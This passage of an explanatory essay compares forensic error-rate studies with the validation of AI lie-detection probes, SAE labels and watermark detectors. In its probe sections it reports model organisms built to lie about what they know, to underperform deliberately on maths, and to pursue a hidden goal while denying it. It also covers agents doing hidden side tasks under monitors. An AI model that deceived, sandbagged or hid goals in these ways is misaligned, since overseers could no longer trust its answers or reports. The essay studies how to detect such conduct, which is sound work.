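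New York's laboratory also wrote that a trained analyst would notice when the software's intermediate results looked wrong, correct the input and run it again. That may be true, but the laboratory did not test it. It is also unclear whose judgement some of the studies measured. According to a memo at the front of Colorado's report, STRmix's developer submitted the summary and data files, and the report carries the company's copyright. Any estimates in the study may therefore have come from the company's staff rather than the analysts who would use the software.

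The laboratories mostly tested samples they already had. Laboratories often encounter mixtures that include relatives in casework, and these are more likely to produce false positives because relatives share many alleles. Only Colorado and Maryland made mixtures specifically to test this. The standard suggests checking the software's accuracy against calculations done another way. For this check, all five reports covered only samples from one person, although simple two-person mixtures would also have been suitable.

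None of the laboratories justified its sample sizes in its report, and the sizes varied widely. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, and New York tested 40 in its second study. Maryland used one four-person sample to measure how much the ratio changes when the software repeats the same analysis, while New York used eight samples. Palm Beach relied partly on its validation of an earlier version of STRmix. An interpretability team could take the same shortcut by reusing last year's validation for a new model.

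The laboratories generally set no explicit pass mark either. In Maryland's tests, the false-positive rate reached 1.3% and the false-negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Without a figure set in advance, it could have described a rate of 30% the same way. New York's first report stated that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix".

No report used its errors to set limits on the kinds of sample that the laboratory would analyse. Some set a band of likelihood ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that analysts would report as inconclusive. This catches weak false positives but not extreme ones, which can occur when a non-contributor shares many alleles with a true contributor. After several false negatives, Colorado advised analysts to be cautious. Outsiders would also struggle to work out limits themselves, because the reports often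 describe the test samples only as "varying" in the amount of DNA or mixture proportions.

These findings do not show that STRmix is unreliable, and five reports on one product cannot represent the roughly 100 that Jin and colleagues expect to exist. STRmix's developers supply a reporting template, which may explain why the five reports are so alike. Court rulings in California and New York suggest that some other laboratories' studies do establish limits. The researchers inferred the standard's goals from its text and a factsheet because the Board had not stated them explicitly. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, and the researchers acknowledge that this experience led them to focus on practices that put defendants at risk.

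The permissive reading is the most debatable choice. A strict assessor might refuse to accept two samples as "sufficient", but under ASB 018 the laboratory's own DNA technical leader reviews and approves the evidence of conformance. Judges may not be much stricter. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that a program complied with the relevant standards, including the Board's, and counted this in favour of admitting its results, which is close to what the critics of the bloodstain standards had feared.

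### How the wording survived public comment

The AAFS Standards Board published the comments on its drafts of ASB 018 along with its replies. In the first round, one commenter warned that laboratories could meet the standard with studies that were "wholly inadequate". The Board's committee called the comment "non-actionable" because it gave no specifics.

Another commenter gave specifics, asking for laboratories to test mixtures from relatives, degraded samples and a range of mixture ratios, and to run every sample more than once. The commenter also asked what a laboratory should do with a case sample containing less DNA than any it had tested. The committee made some changes, including one on relatives, but replied that further requirements would be "overly proscriptive". That objection had some merit, since laboratories use different equipment and handle different evidence, and a number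 that suits one may be wrong for another.

In the second round, the AAFS Standards Board rejected a request to apply the standard to software that laboratories had already validated. It also refused to require access to source code, saying that a laboratory does not need it to complete its own validation. An early draft, NIST's *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, stated that people who design validation studies "shall" know how to calculate and explain likelihood ratios. The committee preferred "should", and the published requirements do not mention such knowledge.

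One commenter got "should" changed to "shall" in the provision on misjudging the number of contributors. In the final text, studies "shall also consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating" that number. The change makes little difference because a laboratory can "consider" the effect by entering a wrong number and noting whether the ratio goes up or down, without measuring how often its analysts get the number wrong or how many errors result.

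The Board has begun to revise these documents. NIST reported that a notice of revision for ASB 018 appeared on 12 September 2025. The proposed scope adds the development and verification of the protocol that laboratories use in casework, so the revised standard could also cover the analyst. The AAFS Standards Board's page *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020) lists the first edition as the published one. A second edition of ASB 030, the bloodstain standard on quality assurance, was open for another round of comments until July 2026, according to the AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Newsletter June 2026* (2026).

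### Wording that an outsider can check

Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do, and any earlier step on which a requirement depends. For example, ASB 018 requires test samples that represent the range a laboratory intends to analyse, but it does not require the laboratory to write that range down, so nobody can check whether the samples represent it.

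This also addresses much of the committee's worry about prescribing too much. A standard can require each laboratory to state its own range and pass mark before testing, without imposing the same ones on all laboratories. A laboratory could still choose a lax pass mark, but a defence lawyer could see the figure and challenge it.

Suppose an interpretability guideline told teams to "stress-test with counterfactual inputs", which means changing an input in one respect and checking whether the tool's output changes as it should. A team might test the SAE feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" by taking a passage that activates it and rewriting the passage so that the word "dishonest" remains but nobody does anything wrong. If the feature stays just as active, the label is probably wrong. But a team could comply with the guideline as worded by rewriting one passage and reporting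 nothing.

A checkable version would divide the instruction into steps:

- Before testing, the team shall list the kinds of text on which it will rely on the label, and the failure rate above which it will stop using it.
- Somebody who did not write the label shall prepare a stated number of passage pairs for each kind of text.
- The team shall publish the number of failures for each kind, and shall not rely on the label where the rate exceeds its limit.

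As in the fourth requirement above, the number of pairs matters. If a label passes all of 10 randomly chosen pairs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If it passes all of 200, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%. The guideline need not require 200 pairs, but it should require the team to report how many it tested and claim no more than that number supports.

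*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes "coverage" as one criterion for evidence. An assessor can check coverage only against a list of the situations that a claim is about, so the developer would have to write that list first.

Lan and colleagues want interpretability guidelines to be minimal, and these steps are compatible with that. A short standard can be demanding if each requirement produces something an outsider can inspect. Before publication, its drafters could also repeat Jin and colleagues' exercise by asking outside critics to read the draft as permissively as possible against existing system cards. If the claim that Mythos 5 knew it was overstepping would pass without an error rate, the wording needs more work.

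## How are error rates measured in forensic science, and have they been measured for probes?

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers that advised the White House, looked for studies that had tested each of seven forensic methods on cases with known answers. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), found good studies for only two of the methods.

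### A valid method and a valid result

PCAST distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that the same examiner reaches the same answer on a second look and that different examiners agree, and have measured how often the answers are right. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case is able to use it well and did so. Even a careful examiner can't get reliable answers from a method that doesn't work.

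The same distinction applies to probes. A study might show that a method for training probes produces good lie detectors. But each model needs a new probe, so a developer that uses the method still has to show that its probe works on its own model.

Slides on the Department of Justice's website summarise PCAST's verdicts on seven forensic methods. Clear empirical tests supported fingerprint comparison and the analysis of DNA from one person or a simple mixture. Bite mark, footwear and microscopic hair comparison had no proper tests. Firearms comparison had one well-designed study. For complex DNA mixtures, it was unclear on what range of samples the software had proved reliable.

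Many practitioners rejected the report. One reply, in the AAFS (2018) conference proceedings, applied PCAST's own criteria to the report, saying it had no peer review, lacked general acceptance and had "an unacceptable error rate". The reply also said that PCAST had followed no proper protocol in reviewing the literature. This complaint is the most substantial, because the verdict on firearms depended on PCAST's decision to discount most of the existing studies. But none of the complaints supplies a missing error rate, and the reply says that forensic scientists were continuing the kind of study PCAST had asked for.

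### How a black-box study works

Fingerprint examiners rely on expertise, rather than a numerical rule, to decide when two prints agree well enough, as *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* explains. Nobody can therefore check the method just by reading its instructions. In an addendum to its report, PCAST wrote that such a method needs a black-box test, in which researchers score conclusions without considering how the examiners reached them.

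To measure how often fingerprint examiners make errors, researchers collect smudged marks and clean prints from people whose identity they know. They pair each mark with a clean print, either from the same finger (a mated pair) or from a different one (a nonmated pair). Examiners, who aren't told which pairs are mated, decide whether each mark is good enough to compare. If it is, they report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. An identification on a nonmated pair is a false positive, and an exclusion on a mated pair is a false negative.

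The choice of pairs can make the test too easy. Examiners can easily distinguish prints that look nothing alike, so researchers search large databases for similar prints from different people. If examiners know that every mark has a match in the set, they can work by elimination, so a sound study includes marks that have none. PCAST also wanted test samples that resemble casework, enough examiners and samples to support the claimed error rate, and testers with no stake in the result.

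Practitioners' own impressions are a poor substitute for measured error rates. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners about error rates in their fields. Some said a false positive was impossible, while others put the false positive rate for comparing patterns such as fingerprints as high as one in two. 79% could not name a source for their estimates.

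### What the fingerprint and firearms studies found

Ulery and colleagues carried out the best-known fingerprint study for the FBI in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each and collected 17,121 decisions. Five examiners made six false identifications between them, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The false-negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners wrongly excluded at least one pair of prints from the same finger.

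A 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher false-positive rate of 4.2%, with 42 false identifications among 995 conclusive answers on nonmated pairs. As many as 35 of these may have been clerical errors, but such errors can also incriminate the wrong person in a real case.

In a study published in 2025, Hicklin and colleagues repeated the FBI study using pairs from searches of the FBI's current database, which is large enough to turn up very similar prints from different people. Their 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses, with a false-positive rate of 0.2% and a false-negative rate of 4.2%. For palm prints, *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a study in which 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions, with a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. According to the review, examiners in all these studies tend to accept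 more false exclusions to avoid false identifications.

These rates are all averages over easy and difficult pairs, so they may be far too low for a badly smudged mark. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* tries to address this by using measurable properties of the images to predict how difficult a comparison will be.

*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats foundational validity as a matter of degree and assesses how far fingerprint examination has come. It notes that the field has produced a good deal of research on lifting prints, image software and training, but considers this less relevant than evidence about whether examiners' decisions are right. Similarly, interpretability researchers have published many papers on how to build a better SAE, but these papers provide little evidence about how often someone who relies on a feature's label will be wrong.

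Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. The one study that PCAST accepted came from Ames Laboratory in 2014 and covered cartridge cases from a single model of pistol. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) tested 173 volunteers on 8,640 comparisons involving three types of firearm. It estimated false-positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and false-negative rates of 2.87% and 1.87% respectively. All three authors worked at the FBI Laboratory, which does firearms casework, so the study doesn't fully meet PCAST's condition on independence.

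### How should researchers count "inconclusive"?

Examiners in these studies could answer "inconclusive" as often as they liked. An examiner who always gave that answer would never make an error, so the error rate depends on how researchers count inconclusive answers.

Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, raised this problem about a study of handwriting comparison. Examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers, and 114 of those decisions wrongly attributed the samples to the same person. The researchers reported a false-positive rate of 3.1%. They had described inconclusive answers as neither correct nor incorrect, but they included them in the total, which in effect counted them as correct. When Kukucka left them out, the rate was 3.6%.

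The choice matters more for firearms, because examiners give more inconclusive answers. In the Ames study, examiners compared 2,178 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns. They made 22 false identifications and 1,421 correct exclusions, and called the other 735 inconclusive.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Handwriting | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 114 / 3,713 = 3.1% | 22 / 2,178 = 1.0% |
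| Left out | 114 / 3,166 = 3.6% | 22 / 1,443 = 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 661 / 3,713 = 17.8% | 757 / 2,178 = 34.8% |

Firearms examiners reply that "inconclusive" is often the right answer because some guns leave too few marks to support a conclusion. They also point out that an inconclusive result doesn't identify anybody as the source. On this view, the bottom row of the table is absurd because it penalizes caution and would push examiners to guess.

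Critics answer that volunteers who know they are being tested have good reason to be cautious. An examiner might call a difficult pair inconclusive in a study but make an identification from similar marks in a real case, where investigators are waiting for an answer. An inconclusive result can also harm an innocent suspect whom a correct exclusion would have cleared.

The practitioners are right that not every inconclusive answer should count as an error. But the middle row is the most useful to a juror who has just heard an examiner declare an identification, because it shows how often examiners were wrong when they gave a definite answer. The simplest remedy is to publish all the counts, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

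Kukucka also objected to the definition of an error. Examiners could say that the same person had "probably" written two samples, but the researchers counted a wrong answer as an error only if it was definite. Researchers validating Anthropic's 1-to-10 scale for evaluation awareness would likewise have to decide in advance whether a wrong score of 5 counts as an error or only a wrong score of 6 or more.

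### How many trials does a low error rate need?

As with an SAE label that passes every test pair, a probe with no false positives on 300 honest responses may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

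For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. To support a claim of one false positive in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 honest responses with no false positives.

The upper bound also matters when a study finds some errors. PCAST recalculated the FBI fingerprint study without inconclusive answers and got a false positive rate of one in 604, with an upper bound of one in 306. For bullets, Monson and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 0.305% to 1.42%, so the true rate could be more than twice their estimate.

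These bounds assume that trials are independent, which is often untrue. A small number of examiners made most of the errors in the firearms study, so Monson and colleagues used a statistical model that allows each examiner to have a different error rate. Probe tests have a similar problem when thousands of responses come from a few dozen prompts. A prompt that causes an error on one response will probably cause errors on every response to it, so the effective number of trials is much smaller than the number of responses.

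### The first strong result for deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which became the standard reference for this kind of tool. They had a model process true statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then trained a probe to separate the two sets of activations. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

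In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce this result at the UK's AI Security Institute and succeeded only by copying what looked like a mistake in the original code. The probe scores every word fragment in a response. The method as described averages these scores within each response, then sets the cut-off so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the fragment scores from all the responses and set the cut-off on those. With the cut-off corrected, the detection rate on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

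Even with the code corrected, the 1% figure has another weakness, because both teams set the cut-off on everyday requests that have nothing to do with deception. This is like testing fingerprint examiners on nonmated pairs that look nothing alike. An honest answer to an awkward question about the model's own goals may score much higher than an honest answer to a request for a recipe, and the 1% figure doesn't measure how often the probe would flag honest answers to awkward questions.

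Cooney and colleagues then tested the probe on harder material. They fine-tuned two related models to produce 13 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known fault. One behaved as if it knew the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The researchers kept the cut-off from the everyday requests and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

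The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on ordinary models that researchers had prompted to lie, but only 0.52 on the model organisms. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the probe flagged lies 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. A probe the researchers designed, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

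The cut-off caused part of the failure. Researchers often report AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that lies tend to score lower than honest answers. The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the model organisms, so its scores contained some information that the cut-off did not use. A high AUROC therefore doesn't give a developer a usable false-positive rate.

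### Probes that respond to something other than lying

One of the eight requirements in *Vacuous standards* is that a practitioner must be unable to guess the right answer without using the method. Many tests of probes break this rule. If every lie follows an instruction to deceive and every honest answer follows an instruction to be helpful, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction.

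von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed how much difference this makes. They told three models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked questions on which the character would be wrong. With the true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants, this produced 8,916 responses, which a researcher checked by hand. Most of the eight existing probes separated true from false answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B.

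The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same instruction to play the character, so the instruction no longer indicated which answers were false. The AUROC of one probe from the Goldowsky-Dill paper fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and that of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The AUROCs of two other probes hardly changed.

Another test paired correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". Seven of the eight probes scored below chance on such questions, apparently because they had learned to detect disobedience. The eighth did well on them but gave reversed scores on some of the other tests.

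von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe of their own on examples that separate truth from obedience, and it scored 0.976 with the shared instruction. They admit that it was bound to do well on the confounders they had designed its training data to remove, and they expect others to turn up. There is also a question about what their main test measures. They count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, but one could argue that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying.

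### A larger probe with better results

The strongest positive results come from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI. They built a set of 163,016 transcripts, which they believe is the largest of its kind, and trained their main probes on 152,980 of them. Some of the probes read several layers and many words at once. They tested whether the probes could spot an AI agent working on a hidden task alongside the one its user had requested. On one set of these tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions.

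They also tested seven of the types of model organism from Cooney and colleagues' study and one of their own. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, so the earlier failure was at least partly because the probes were simpler. But asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", took much less work and did about as well. The median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

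The eighth organism steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a false-positive rate of 2–3%, but only 2% of the same denials when the user appeared to be on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the hidden goal when it is acting as an assistant to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version would have got a clean result even though the model had a hidden goal. A validation report would therefore have to list the kinds of conversation in which the probe works, just as a DNA laboratory should list the kinds of sample on which its method works.

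The researchers warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments, and their design supports this concern. When they compared detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, they set the cut-off on the test data itself, so that exactly 1% of the harmless steps exceeded it. Nobody measured the false-positive rate of that cut-off on new data. The rate also applies to each step an agent takes, so an honest agent that takes 100 steps would set off one false alarm on average. In the longer tasks, they reduced false positives by asking the model whether it had worked towards "a hidden side task", a question that assumes the overseer already knows what to look for.

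### Do these tests meet the forensic criteria?

| Test | Independent testers? | Realistic cases? | Known answers? | Enough trials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | No | Partly; prompts induced much of the deception | Inferred from the situation | Not for false positives, because the 1% comes from unrelated requests |
| Cooney and colleagues | Yes, except for their own probe | Partly; the researchers trained the lies in | Checked against the model's written reasoning | Many responses, but only 13 trained models |
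| von Klinski and colleagues | Yes, except for their own probe | No; single questions to a model playing a character | Facts checked by hand, but "lie" is open to dispute | 8,916 responses, but only 15 characters |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | No | Closer; long tasks with tools, but on instructions to sabotage | AI judges labelled the steps | 3,840 runs, but no false-positive rate on new data |

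No probe test meets all four criteria. The forensic studies don't either, because their volunteers usually know they are being tested, but their researchers know for certain which finger left each print. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Chughtai also co-wrote the Goldowsky-Dill paper.

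Errors in the labels can spread from one study to the next. One popular test set marks a model as lying if it answers a question about biological or cyber weapons correctly in a neutral setting and wrongly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues used a second AI model to check these labels for Llama 3.3 70B, and the second model's labels differed for 34% of the answers marked as lies. The second model could be wrong, but spot checks by hand also found many errors in the underlying questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), published a month later, uses the same type of test as one of its four measures of how well probes generalise.

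All the results in the table also come from models with public weights. They show that probes can detect lies in some conditions, but they don't give an error rate for any tool that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.

### The same questions about AI watermarks

Other AI tools raise the same problem. An AI system can watermark its text by slightly favouring certain words, which creates a statistical pattern that a detector can later use to recognise the text as machine-written. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked whether such a detector's result would be good enough for a court.

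The researchers tested three watermarking methods on 30 watermarked texts each. The detectors missed 70%, 83% and 80% of the texts before anyone tried to remove the watermark. After an AI model reworded the texts, the detectors missed almost all of those they had caught before. On reworded human texts, two detectors gave no false positives in 237 trials, which the researchers correctly report as a rate of up to 1.6%. The third, an open-source version of Google's SynthID, gave 10 in 184, or 5.4%.

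SynthID's detector can also return "uncertain", and it did so for all 24 watermarked texts it missed. The 80% miss rate counts these results as errors. If they are excluded, the detector missed none, but only six texts remain.

Tamim and Khan judged that each method fully met two of the five *Daubert* criteria, because researchers can test it and have published peer-reviewed work on it. They found no controlling standards and no stable error rate, since the measured rates depended heavily on the set-up. Their study was small, used texts of only about 50 words or word fragments, and did not test Google's commercial version.

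They also devised a 60-point score for forensic readiness, with a pass mark of 40. The score includes points for documentation, efficiency and ease of access, and the method that missed 83% of its own watermarks scored exactly 40.

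## Do different teams get the same result from the same tool?

If two teams apply the same probe to the same data and reach different conclusions, even a carefully measured error rate from one team is a poor guide to the other's work. Forensic scientists look for this problem with interlaboratory studies, in which an organiser gives many laboratories the same material and compares their answers.

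### What happened when laboratories interpreted the same DNA

*NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (2018) describes two large studies that NIST ran in 2005 and 2013. NIST sent the laboratories electronic data instead of physical samples, so differences between their answers would come from interpretation and not from their instruments.

In MIX05, 69 laboratories returned results on four mock sexual assault cases, each with DNA from a victim and an attacker. In one case, the attacker had contributed about a quarter of the DNA. The laboratories had to work out his profile and state how often an unrelated person would fit the evidence by chance. Seven laboratories used the same data and the same population, yet their answers ranged from 1 in 435,000 to 1 in 1.2 quadrillion. In a region of five million people, about a dozen would fit at the first figure and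 only the attacker at the second.

Part of this spread arose because some laboratories were more cautious than others. The laboratory with the most extreme figure correctly deduced the attacker's alleles at all 13 markers. Another laboratory used a higher cut-off for telling signal from noise, worked out only two markers in full, and gave 1 in 930,000. Answers were much more consistent when most of the DNA was the attacker's and his alleles rarely overlapped with the victim's.

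In MIX13, 108 laboratories from 46 US states, the federal government and Canada compared five mock mixtures with the profiles of suspects, some of whom had not contributed to the mixtures.

| Suspect | In the mixture? | Included | Excluded | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, two-person mixture | Yes | 108 | 0 | 0 |
| 2C, smallest of three contributors | Yes | 15 | 32 | 61 |
| 3B, three-person mixture | No | 1 | 90 | 14 |
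| 5C, four-person mixture | No | 74 | 7 | 27 |

Three laboratories reported no result for suspect 3B.

The 74 laboratories that included suspect 5C as a possible contributor to the mixture agreed with each other but were wrong. Nearly all of them had calculated what share of the population has only alleles that appear somewhere in the mixture. This calculation ignores whether the suspect and three other people could together have produced the pattern. *Inter and intra-variation observed from a NIST interlaboratory study on DNA mixture* (slides by Coble, Bright and colleagues, 2015) reports that the resulting figures for 5C ranged from 1 in 9 to 1 in 344,000.

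NIST made this case unusually hard. It chose four people whose combined DNA never showed more than four alleles at a marker, the most two people could produce. It could not find a real person who shared enough alleles with the mixture, so it invented 5C's profile to fit. The 69% inclusion rate is therefore not an estimate of how often laboratories make this mistake in casework. NIST's *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018) adds that some laboratories skipped the review by a second analyst that a real case would have had.

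Laboratories still differed when they were given the same settings. For one two-person mixture, NIST told all the laboratories which two signal cut-offs to use. At one marker, a signal could have come from the unknown person or from an error in copying the DNA. Among the laboratories that had deduced a profile and supplied details, 19% dropped the marker, 38% left the person's second allele open, 35% settled on one pair of alleles, and 8% considered several pairs.

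Colleagues in the same laboratory could disagree just as much. In one laboratory, eight analysts gave figures for suspect 1A that differed by a factor of about ten billion. In another, all 25 analysts gave the same figure. So agreement was possible, at least on an easy mixture, and a more specific protocol may explain it. Coble and colleagues nonetheless concluded that "mixture interpretation is still all over the place".

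### Did guidelines and software fix the problem?

The results of MIX05 influenced the 2010 national guidelines on DNA mixtures, which came out three years before MIX13, but not every laboratory followed them. In MIX13, one laboratory combined two kinds of calculation within a single profile, which the guidelines advise against.

MIX13 helped persuade US laboratories to adopt probabilistic genotyping software, which makes many of the choices analysts used to make by hand. The only participating laboratory to use such software on the four-person mixture correctly rejected 5C. In a separate 2014 study, 12 laboratories used the same program on three samples from real cases, and their answers agreed more closely than before. But nobody knew who had contributed to those samples, so the study could not show whether the answers were right.

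Kalafut (2022) presented a larger comparison, in which eight laboratories used STRmix on 115 mixtures and calculated more than 61 million likelihood ratios. The comparison was partly a reply to NIST's 2021 draft review of the evidence on DNA mixtures. The draft concluded that laboratories had not made enough data public for outsiders to assess how reliable their interpretation was. According to Kalafut, the draft also said that the field needed agreed criteria for acceptable reliability, and that differences between analysts and between laboratories added uncertainty.

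NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft, according to Forensic Magazine's *NIST Publishes Report on DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods*. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), covers 20 published comparisons of the software. It still has a table of problems with the available information and a list of what a reader would need to assess a likelihood ratio. Eleven years after MIX13, the strongest forensic discipline had better tools but had not fully established how far to trust them on difficult samples.

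### How much do SAE scores change on a second run?

Researchers who design a new SAE usually defend it with scores from SAEBench, the most widely used test suite for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether six SAEBench evaluations give stable and sensible scores.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on one unchanged SAE, varying only the random seed, which determines, among other things, which examples the program draws. The most consistent metrics varied by about 0.2% of their average, while one version of a metric called Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) varied by 23%. TPP trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then switches off the SAE features that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe's accuracy drops more than the others'.

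If *s* is the standard deviation over the five runs, two SAEs with one run each must differ by at least

*t* × *s* × √2

before a researcher can be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise. The √2 is there because both scores vary, and *t* is 2.78 for five runs. For that version of TPP, *s* is 0.021, so the difference must be at least 0.083. The average score was only 0.094.

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. At one common setting, TPP scores fell as the SAE trained, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Scores on another metric, Spurious Correlation Removal, fell too. Chanin advises researchers not to use either metric.

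The most practical test used four versions of one SAE design, differing in a single setting. Chanin trained each version from three random starting points and scored it at ten stages. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the versions clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven only measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations. On several others, each of the three starting points produced a different winner. A researcher who trained each version only once would have published a winner determined largely by the random seed. Apart from the reconstruction metrics, the most reliable metric used 113 data sets, whereas an older version of it used 5.

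### Do automated labels get stable scores?

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers often have one language model write the labels and a second model score them. The second model may use a label to predict how active the feature will be on each word (simulation) or which passages will activate it (detection).

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the scores depend on choices that researchers often make without much thought. They used SAEs from two fairly small models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 active features in each experiment. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

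ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The variance within a feature is how much its score moves when the researchers change one choice and keep everything else the same. An ICC of 1 means the choice makes no difference. An ICC near 0 means a feature's score under one choice is useless for predicting its score under another. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor.

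| What the researchers changed | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

Rewording a label made little difference, but drawing a new set of passages from the same texts changed the scores almost completely. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, even though individual features moved up and down. The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Anyone who uses a single draw to pick the best-labelled features for a safety monitor is therefore choosing partly by chance.

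On every metric, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design for less than 7%. Some of the sensitivity to the texts may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, and a difference in content doesn't explain that well.

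The test items can also reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a public collection of label scores for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. To score a label, a language model is given passages with some words marked and classifies whether those words fit the label. In passages that activate a feature, the most active word is usually in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the label.

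The store does not record which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. Under a different assumption about the marks, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and its lead was no longer statistically clear. A second rule, which only counted the marks, did not depend on that assumption and reached 0.969. Chen found no sign that the language models had used the shortcut, but few items could have revealed it. The finding therefore shows only that a scorer could pass the test without understanding any label.

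In each of these three studies, one researcher or team changed the settings or analysed stored results, whereas NIST let 108 laboratories work in their own way. The SAE studies show that reasonable choices can change a result, but not how much results would differ between real interpretability teams.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested a great many spots separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% cut-off, 1,000 tests of pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

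*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, using random weights instead of trained ones and 300 sentences from film reviews as input. Several patterns in the activations correlate with whether a review is positive, though according to the paper, these would probably disappear after correcting for the number of tests. A probe trained on the same activations also predicts whether a review is positive more accurately than guessing.

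A correction for multiple tests won't necessarily remove the probe's result, because the probe has found a real pattern in the film reviews. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "dreadful" without detecting anything the network learned in training.

The problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as well as probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs. In one of them, researchers scored SAE features from trained and random networks and got similar overall scores in several settings, so a high score did not show that a feature reflected anything the network had learned.

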